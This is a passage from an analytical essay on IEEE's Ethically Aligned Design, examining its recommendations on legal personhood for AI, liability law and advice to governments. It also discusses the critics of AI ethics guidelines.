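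3. The law already treats corporations and government bodies as persons, so a legal person need not be human.
4. Corporations, however, consist of human beings, who usually control them. A/IS do not consist of people, and people may not control them.
5. People could therefore abuse the status, as shareholders have abused the corporate form, and would have less reason to make their systems safe.

The committee illustrated the last step with a burglar who breaks a window with a hammer. The hammer's manufacturer is not responsible, because the burglar's decision, which lawyers call an intervening cause, comes between the sale and the damage. If an AI system were a legal person, its decision might protect its maker in the same way. The maker would then have less to lose from selling a dangerous product.

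Legal personhood for machines could reduce human responsibility for harm, but the committee overstated this risk in writing that personhood "would limit or eliminate" some of that responsibility. Employees are legal persons, yet their employers must pay for many of the accidents employees cause at work. A legislature could make the developers of an electronic person liable in the same way. The committee acknowledged that courts would still consider foreseeability, reasonable care and strict liability. Its argument is strongest against a law that grants machines personhood and changes nothing else.

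The fourth step has a similar gap. Corporations are given rights because this is useful to people, and the same could be true of some machines. In a passage that Heller quotes, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott suggests that driverless cars might need to hold insurance policies directly to cover injured pedestrians. Abbott does not support AI personhood and thinks that AI does not morally deserve rights. But in Abbott's example, a car could hold one kind of contract without having the full set of rights that worried the committee.

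### Property, animals and agents

The committee considered several alternatives, including treating A/IS as property. Doing so makes it simpler to decide who is responsible for harm, but property does not normally make legally significant decisions by itself. Governments would also need new rules on ownership and third-party use.

Animal law offers a way of dealing with property that acts independently. In the common law tradition, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for any injury it causes, while the owner of a dog may be liable only after learning that it is dangerous. Legislators could similarly set stricter rules for riskier machines. Under agency law, a person who appoints an agent is bound by what the agent does within its authority. That suits software that buys and sells for its owner, but agency law traditionally assumes that the agent is a person, so applying it would still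 require a decision about the software's legal status. Ethically Aligned Design also lists children, prisoners, guardianship and powers of attorney, but does not explain how any of these would apply.

In the executive summary, however, IEEE wrote that it is "clear" that A/IS should come under the applicable regimes of property law. In the chapter, the committee placed property "at one extreme" of a range of options and described its defects. IEEE may have meant only that property law should apply for now, but a minister who read the summary and skipped page 255 would think the committee had settled a question that it left open.

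### The seven recommendations

The committee's main recommendation is not to give autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS) full legal personhood "at this time". It thought personhood might bring some economic benefits, but that the technology was not developed enough for personhood to be legally or morally appropriate.

It also asked governments and industry to identify decisions that they should never delegate to A/IS, and to adopt rules that keep those decisions under human control. Such rules could set a firmer limit than the four principles for adopting A/IS in courts, which a well-tested system might satisfy however grave its task. But the committee named no such decisions here, which leaves legislators without a specific rule to adopt. Version 1 had named one kind, court decisions, given the abilities of AI in 2016.

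Ethically Aligned Design makes three more recommendations. Governments should assess alternatives such as agency and animal law. They should search existing law, especially company law, for loopholes that could give A/IS legal autonomy, and amend it where appropriate. Manufacturers and operators should learn how each country classifies their systems and comply with the law everywhere the systems could operate.

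Ethically Aligned Design describes three developments that might justify reconsidering legal personhood for A/IS. A system might display self-awareness and consciousness. A legal order might stop putting human rights and dignity first. Or technology might let people predict and control A/IS easily and reliably, so that granting them personhood would be no more dangerous than granting it to corporations.

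These conditions do not fit together well. Consciousness would matter because the system might have interests of its own. Yet the committee wrote in its final recommendation that the interest of humanity, and not the interests of autonomous systems, must remain the guiding principle. Consciousness could therefore be grounds for reconsidering a machine's legal status, but the machine's interests would not count in the decision. Reliable control would make personhood safer but would also remove much of the reason for it, since the people in control could be liable instead.

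### The European Parliament and the scholars

The committee's reading list includes the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the best-known official proposal in this area. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots "in the long run" (Out-Law News, *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*), but did not make them legal persons. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, quotes the Parliament's underlying committee report, which presented the status as one possible solution among others, for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

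The Parliament's more immediate idea was compulsory insurance for driverless cars and a fund to ensure full compensation for victims, according to FIAMC's *Robots*. These would help a victim far more than the right to sue a car that has no assets. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood.

The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo thinks the argument confused legal agency with legal personhood. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), he distinguishes the two and urges policymakers to consider new forms of accountability and liability for what robots do. Software might, for example, conclude a contract that binds its owner without having any rights of its own. In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo adds that the 2017 resolution made the debate ideological. The IEEE committee partly avoided this by listing intermediate options, but it still devoted most of its argument to full personhood,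 the easiest version to reject.

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant went further than the committee, arguing that legal personhood for machines was morally unnecessary and legally troublesome, because people could use an electronic person to escape liability and its victims might have no effective way to hold it to account. The paper is not independent support for IEEE's position, since Grant sat on the Law Committee and Bryson co-chaired another committee in the initiative.

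Claudio Novelli, writing as a doctoral candidate in Bologna and Luxembourg, argues on functional grounds for personhood under civil law. Novelli defines a legal person as anything that holds one or more legal positions, so lawmakers could give AI systems only the positions that serve a purpose. The argument concentrates on liability. It avoids most of the committee's objections because it doesn't depend on machines being like people or on giving them everything a corporation has. But it is hard to find a purpose for this limited personhood that ordinary insurance doesn't already serve. If a company must already insure its robots, injured people gain little from being able to sue the robot as well. Limited personhood would be more useful where no identifiable owner or operator remains.

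Shawn Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) describes how someone might create that situation deliberately. A founder sets up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that binds it to follow a piece of software's decisions. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The software has no rights of its own, but it controls a legal person that can own property and make contracts. Matthew Scherer, another lawyer on the committee's reading list, disputes that American company statutes allow this, and many of those statutes dissolve a company that stays without members. Case law has not settled the question, so the committee's advice to look for loopholes is one of its more practical suggestions.

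### The law in late 2026

Existing law offers many ways to assign responsibility for AI. Turner's *Responsibility for AI* lists negligence, product liability, vicarious liability (as when employers pay for their employees' mistakes), contracts, insurance, no-fault compensation and criminal law. Each is difficult to apply to a system that acts independently and in ways nobody foresaw.

The EU has concentrated on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Injured people must prove that a defect caused their loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order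 companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

This deals with opacity more effectively than the committee's records and audits, because the company bears some of the risk that nobody can explain the accident. But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and loss of data, so a defendant who spent an extra year in prison because of a wrong risk score would generally have no claim under it for that year.

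In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which might have helped more of these people. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI and to show that someone's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

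California has dealt with the problem in the hammer example. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a maker is not liable for everything its product does.

Other states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood. These laws follow the committee's main recommendation, but the committee limited it to "at this time", while the laws contain no conditions for reconsideration. They also may not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is a company, and a ban on AI personhood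 does not clearly prevent software from running one.

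## Advice to legislators and the building of government expertise

Legislators who want to regulate AI need principles to work from and staff who understand the technology. The Policy Committee addressed both needs in the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, where IEEE sets out five aims for governments:

1. Found A/IS policy on internationally recognized human rights.
2. Develop expertise in A/IS within government.
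3. Make governance and ethics central to the research, development, acquisition and use of A/IS.
4. Regulate for public safety and responsible design.
5. Educate the public about the effects of A/IS on society.

### The rights-based approach

The committee wanted all five aims to follow a rights-based approach, which starts by identifying who holds a right and who has a duty to uphold it. Suppose a welfare agency uses software to look for fraud. The claimants hold the rights and the agency has the duties, so the agency can't justify wrongly cutting off some claimants by pointing to the money it saves overall.

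Six considerations make up the approach:

- **Responsibility.** Identify the right holders and the duty bearers, and oblige the duty bearers to fulfil all human rights.
- **Accountability.** Oblige states to act in the public interest and open their A/IS policies to scrutiny.
- **Participation.** Encourage right holders, duty bearers and other interested parties to take part.
- **Nondiscrimination.** Give particular attention to vulnerable groups, which each country should determine locally.
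- **Empowerment.** Enable people to claim and exercise their rights.
- **Corporate responsibility.** Ensure that companies follow the approach and do not "willingly provide" A/IS to anyone who will use them to violate human rights.

The committee based these on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, also known as the Ruggie principles after John Ruggie, the UN special representative who wrote them. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011. They cover the state's duty to protect people, the company's responsibility to respect their rights, and remedies for victims.

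The committee called the Ruggie principles "the internationally recognized legal framework" for human rights standards. This is misleading because the principles are not binding. The United Nations text states that nothing in them should be read as "creating new international law obligations". Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and the principles explain what those existing duties mean for business. A legislator who relied on the committee's description might think companies already had a legal duty to follow the principles and that no new law was needed.

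The principles were still a sensible choice. Their main innovation is human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for the harm its business might do, tries to prevent it, and accounts for the results. Some national laws and EU legislation have since made versions of this compulsory for certain companies.

The committee left due diligence out of its six considerations, and "willingly" is a much weaker test. A company that sold facial recognition software to a police force without asking how the police would use it could say that it had not willingly contributed to any abuse, whereas due diligence would have required it to ask. The committee also said little about remedies, beyond empowering people to claim their rights.

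Letting each country decide which groups are vulnerable is risky too. It allows for differences between societies, but a government that persecutes a minority is unlikely to list that minority as vulnerable.

### Do governments know enough?

The Policy Committee wrote that governing A/IS requires technical expertise "that governments currently do not possess", and that there was a consensus on this in industry and academia. It cited no source for either claim. An endnote to the recommendation that follows lists bodies that also wanted governments to develop expertise, including the US National Science and Technology Council, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. But the Policy Committee gave no figures on technical staff or vacancies to show the size of the problem.

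The claim is also too broad. The Law Committee's best example of sound testing, the document-search trials, came from NIST, a government laboratory. Companies also have an interest in saying that governments know too little, since officials without their own experts will have to ask the companies for advice.

Many agencies, however, lack expertise. IEEE's *The Benefits of a Multidisciplinary Lens for Artificial Intelligence Systems Ethics* (2023), a guide for educators that Havens co-wrote, reports 936 million downloads of education apps in the first quarter of the pandemic. Many education ministries had ordered teaching to continue, and the guide asks who had vetted the apps or certified their privacy terms. A ministry with a few software specialists could at least have published a list of apps it had checked.

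The quickest remedy for governments' lack of expertise in the policy chapter of Ethically Aligned Design is fellowships and rotations, in which technologists would spend an extended time in political offices and policymakers would work with organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, ARTICLE 19 or Privacy International. The chapter also recommends that governments share what they learn about AI legislation, consumer protection and job losses from automation, partly through existing arrangements such as those around the EU's data protection law. Sharing would cost little and could help small countries that can't afford many specialists.

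The third remedy was education in science, technology and ethics, from primary school onwards. This is a slow way to staff a regulator, because children who started primary school when the First Edition came out are still at school.

The committee did not discuss pay, budgets or permanent posts, which probably matter more than any of these schemes. A fellow who leaves after a year takes most of their knowledge with them, and an agency that can't match industry salaries will struggle to replace them. The committee also set no rules on conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan from an AI company could help write the rules for that company and then return to it.

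In March 2025 the US General Services Administration closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies build and buy software. That December, the government announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms, with technology companies as partners. The plan is close to what Ethically Aligned Design recommended, on a large scale, but it replaces lasting expertise with temporary staff and strengthens the government's ties to industry. Britain's AI Security Institute has instead hired its own researchers, including senior people who had left OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

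### Research, safety and public education

For its third aim, the Policy Committee asked governments to fund research on how to govern A/IS and to support work that benefits the public but may not be profitable. It also wanted international standards that include independent ways to certify and audit systems. Although this aim includes "acquisition", the advice on what governments should demand from suppliers is in the Law chapter, not in the recommendations under this aim.

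The recommendations on public safety contain little about safety. The committee said that regulation should deal with predictability, risk management and certification, among other things. It recommended that policymakers study other countries' work, prepare their economies for A/IS, keep to the rights-based approach and expect conflicts with existing law. It did not recommend testing before sale, accident reporting or a safety regulator.

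Committee co-chairs Peter Brooks and Mina Hanna wrote in a summary for IEEE-USA, the body for IEEE's American members, that nobody can certify safety without standards and testing authorities. They could have recommended that governments set up such authorities.

The committee said only that liability questions involving agency, strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and parental liability would need "legal research and deliberation". It added in an endnote that risk management includes considering the precautionary principle, under which a regulator may act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. The committee did not address the hard part of applying this principle to a new technology, which is deciding when to act.

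The fifth aim, public education, includes university courses for lawyers and legislators, public outreach, and an international forum to agree on good practice. The committee also wanted governments to give independent journalists access to technical expertise. This could improve reporting, provided that journalists choose the experts, because a ministry that chose them could steer coverage of its own systems.

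Brooks and Hanna called a well-informed public an important step towards "society's acceptance of A/IS". But people who learn more about a system may have good reasons to reject it. The Law Committee put this better when it wrote that an assessment of a system's operators might lead to "informed distrust".

### What the Law chapter asks of lawmakers

The Law chapter has 50 numbered recommendations. Eight only refer back to two earlier ones, which leaves 42. Nearly all state what a named group "should" do.

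| Who should act | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, policymakers or regulators, alone or with others | 19 | Protect whistleblowers |
| Creators | 7 | Build in safeguards against incompetent use |
| Operators, legal professionals and others who use the results | 6 | Follow the guidance on measuring effectiveness |
| Creators together with operators or buyers | 5 | Specify responsibility in contracts |
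| Other groups, or nobody named | 5 | Develop standards for measuring effectiveness (industry associations) |

Of the 19 recommendations for public authorities, only those on notice and appeal, whistleblowers, procurement, and loopholes in company law clearly call for binding rules. Most of the others concern funding, education, consultation, or points to consider when drafting rules on disclosure. The committee proposed no penalties or deadlines for any of the 19.

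Two of the less prominent recommendations could have practical effects without a major new law. One is that regulators should let insurers consider whether a creator or operator follows the four principles. A police software company that refused to test its product might then pay more for insurance. The other is that governments should help set up ways to share information about errors, so that if one police force found a systematic fault in its facial recognition software, other forces using it would find out.

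The Law Committee left the details to each country, writing in an endnote that its recommendations were "general guidance" and that societies would put them into practice differently. This is reasonable for a document meant for both common law and civil law countries, whose courts work differently. But a legislator still has to decide, for instance, how soon a defendant should receive notice and whether a court may rely on a score if the defendant received none.

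In endnote 8, the committee briefly described how voluntary practices can become enforceable:

1. People try out a wide range of practices.
2. A group settles on the best ones and agrees to follow them.
3. Some of these become formal standards, which people can enforce through contracts, professional codes or legislation.
4. Enforcement makes the activity reliable enough for a whole society to depend on it, and new institutions form around it.

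This is a plausible account of how some professions developed, but it doesn't explain why anyone with power would take the third step. A vendor that benefits from weak standards may resist stronger ones, and people harmed by a bad risk score usually have no seat on a standards committee. Passing the law first doesn't avoid the problem either. In the EU, late technical standards helped delay the AI Act's high-risk rules.

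### Is non-binding guidance useless?

Several critics of AI ethics guidelines have discussed *Ethically Aligned Design* by name. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines, including version 1 and the First Edition. The First Edition was the longest, at about 108,000 words, and covered 18 of the 22 issues on his list, more than any other document. It was one of only two that addressed whistleblower protection.

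Hagendorff concluded that guidelines mostly do not change what people in AI do, because ethics has only weak means of enforcement, such as damage to a company's reputation. He also argued that companies use their own guidelines to persuade legislators that laws are unnecessary. He classed the IEEE documents as coming from industry, but this second criticism fits them poorly, since both committees asked for legislation or regulation.

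In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn argues that ethical principles are meaningless because people dispute what they require, isolated because the industry and its schools largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. He lists *Ethically Aligned Design* among the principles he calls "largely useless". The first charge applies to fairness, which the Law Committee declined to define, but not to the recommendation on whistleblowers, which a legislature could turn into a statute. The charge of toothlessness is correct as long as no government acts on the advice.

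When the First Edition appeared, there was little evidence that guidelines fail. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) reports that earlier computing guidelines did not seem to be effective, and that a recent version of *Ethically Aligned Design* acknowledged that the same was likely for AI. But *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019), which calls the IEEE guidelines perhaps the most prominent of their kind, notes that no empirical data confirmed this expectation.

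Defenders of flexible guidance call it soft law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* quotes a definition by Gary Marchant, a law professor who also sat on the Law Committee, in which soft law sets out expectations that are "not directly enforceable by government". Its advantage is speed, which Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* illustrates with nanotechnology. Some experts insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but some 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it. An organisation can also try out soft law and drop whatever fails.

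The Carnegie Council article adds that soft law works better when people see it as legitimate and when it has credible indirect enforcement. This is a good reason to take the Law Committee's advice on procurement and insurance seriously, since a software company can ignore a principle without penalty but will notice if it loses a government contract. Someone still has to check whether the company complies. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) cites the First Edition on the value of ethics review boards, but argues that an effective review system for AI needs a legitimate external authority to set its terms.

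A static document also goes out of date. An interviewee in Naked Capitalism's *Developing Industry Standards Won’t Give AI a Conscience* (2019) suggested adding a public, continuously updated collection of AI failures. The Law Committee's error-sharing proposal would provide some of this for courts and police.

### Citation and influence

*On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* the most extensive effort of its kind to date, partly because of its proposals for policymakers and legislators. This praises the document's scope but does not show that any legislator used it.

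The most plausible route to influence is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted its AI principles, which also cover human rights, transparency and accountability. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), an expert group with representatives of 20 governments and people from business, labour, civil society and science helped develop the principles. Two Policy Committee members, Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe, belonged to the group and could have brought IEEE's ideas to it. Ideas could also have passed from the OECD to IEEE, because two OECD officials commented on the draft Law chapter. The overlap can't show who influenced whom, especially since many other groups were proposing similar principles.

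The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now lists *Ethically Aligned Design* but records no use cases for it and states that the OECD does not vet or endorse entries.

IEEE bodies have continued the work. The 2023 guide for educators quotes the First Edition throughout and recommends its principles for teaching. That year, the IEEE Standards Association and the Carnegie Council also held three expert workshops on soft law for AI. The Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* draws on these workshops.

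A file of testimony to the Maryland legislature contains IEEE-USA's *Democratic Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Unlike *Ethically Aligned Design*, it is an official position, adopted by IEEE-USA's board. In it, IEEE-USA asks the US government to require disclosure of when AI and automated decision systems are in use and how they may affect people. The Law Committee had made a similar recommendation for legal cases two years earlier, but IEEE-USA does not cite it.
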